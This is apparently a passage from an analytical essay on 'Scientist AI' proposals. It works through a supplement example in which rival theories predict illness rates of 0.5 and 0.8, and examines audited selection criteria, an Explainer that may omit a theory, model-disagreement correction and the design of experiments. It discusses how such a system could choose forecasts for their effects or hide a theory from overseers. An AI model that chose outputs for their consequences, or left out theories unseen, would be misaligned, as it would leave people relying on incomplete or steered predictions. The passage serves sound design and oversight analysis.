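In the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest making such choices without considering their consequences, for example by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". This would prevent the system from choosing a forecast because of the effects it would have. But the rule isn't necessarily cautious. Applied to the two supplement theories, it would choose between illness rates of 0.5 and 0.8. A probability of 0.5 commits least about whether a given person will be ill, so the rule would choose the reverse theory's prediction and the agency would approve the program.

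Fornasiere and colleagues recommend averaging the rival theories. The average is 0.65 only if the system has both theories and the right weights, so this remedy depends on fixing the weights in advance.

The 2026 paper allows some choices to depend on their consequences. Under its Requirement 5.19, every selection made outside the Predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria. This covers whether to release an answer and which of several forecasts to choose when each would come true. The criteria may include the training objective, accuracy on existing data and fixed sets of tests. They may also include predicted harm, so the system could release the forecast that would lead to the least harm.

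It makes sense to consider harm when a forecast comes true because people hear it. If fewer people would fall ill when only 20% join the program, releasing a forecast that 20% will join would help prevent illness. But choosing a theory because it predicts less harm would be wishful thinking. Although the reverse theory predicts less illness than the forward theory, choosing it doesn't make the supplement safer.

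The requirement also doesn't cover the Explainer's choice of topics, which is the choice that matters most here. The Explainer's average is part of the Predictor's output, so this choice is not a selection outside the Predictor. Designers could extend the requirement to cover it, for example by requiring the Explainer to raise both immediate and delayed injuries for every drug and keep a record for auditors. In the liver example, this would have made it possible to consider accumulation, but only because someone had already thought of delayed injury as a category.

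### Finding out which theory is right

When models disagree about cases with known outcomes, the outcomes can show which model to correct. Haghighat and colleagues build on an idea from Roth and others that if two models disagree substantially about a group of cases, at least one must be wrong about them. Their method finds the pairs of models that disagree most, identifies the model in each pair that is less accurate on the disputed cases, and shifts that model's predictions towards the true outcomes and the average prediction of all the models. It keeps a change only if accuracy on those cases improves.

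They applied this to 25 models of the COMPAS data. Before the corrections, many pairs of models gave the same person probabilities more than five percentage points apart. The corrections reduced the rate of these disagreements by 99.8%, and accuracy was 0.7% lower than with a simple average of the original models. On census data about income, disagreements fell by 99.7% and accuracy rose by 0.3%.

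If the models share a bias, the method can't find it by looking for disagreements. Haghighat and colleagues add a second step that compares each model with the outcomes of similar cases, which can reveal some shared errors. An optional third step changes the recorded outcomes that the models, on average, most confidently contradict. This may remove mistakes from the data, but it could also remove the evidence against a shared bias.

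The supplement theories make the same prediction for every existing record, so there is nothing to reconcile until an experiment provides outcomes for which their predictions differ.

Suppose the agency gives the supplement to people chosen at random. If the forward theory is true, each person falls ill with probability 0.8. Under the reverse theory, the probability is 0.5. As Bengio and colleagues note in their 2024 paper, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true theory grows on average by the relative entropy between the two theories' predictions. If the forward theory is true, that is

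$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193$$

per person. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so the agency needs about 16 people. Individual experiments will vary. With 16 people, the odds reach 20 to 1 about 60% of the time, and about 8% of the time the result favors the wrong theory.

An experiment can overcome a moderate bias. If a network gives the forward theory 30% of the weight, evidence favoring that theory 20 to 1 raises its weight to 90%. The prediction becomes 0.77, and the agency blocks the program.

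It can also reveal that the network left out a theory. If the forward theory is true, about 13 of the 16 people should fall ill. Under the reverse theory, there is only about a 1% chance that 13 or more would. If the network proposed only the reverse theory, an ordinary fit check could then detect that that theory fits the data badly.

But if the supplement is harmful, the experiment causes about five extra illnesses. The agency could avoid this by withholding the supplement from 16 people instead. The forward theory then predicts an illness rate of 0.2 and the reverse theory still predicts 0.5, so the experiment is just as informative. If the forward theory is true, withholding the supplement also prevents about five illnesses.

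Whoever picks the experiment can also influence the result. In the liver example, a second two-year trial would not help the company predict long-term damage, because both theories predict that patients will be healthy after two years. A ten-year trial would distinguish them, but nobody would have a reason from the network to run one if it never proposed accumulation. A network that recommends both the theories and the experiments can therefore leave out a theory and also fail to recommend the experiment that would reveal the omission.

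A pilot of the action itself depends less on the network. If two theories predict different effects for the supplement program, they usually predict different effects for a small version of it too, even if no one has proposed both theories. However, a pilot can miss harms that are rare, take many years to appear, or arise only when the whole population takes part. Some harms are also too serious to risk even in a pilot.

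Fornasiere and colleagues don't want Scientist AI to seek experiments itself, so people would have to notice when an experiment is needed. A predicted range of 0.5 to 0.8 shows that two theories disagree, which a single prediction of 0.65 doesn't show.

No experiment can separate theories that agree about everything observable, but such theories also agree about how many people will fall ill.
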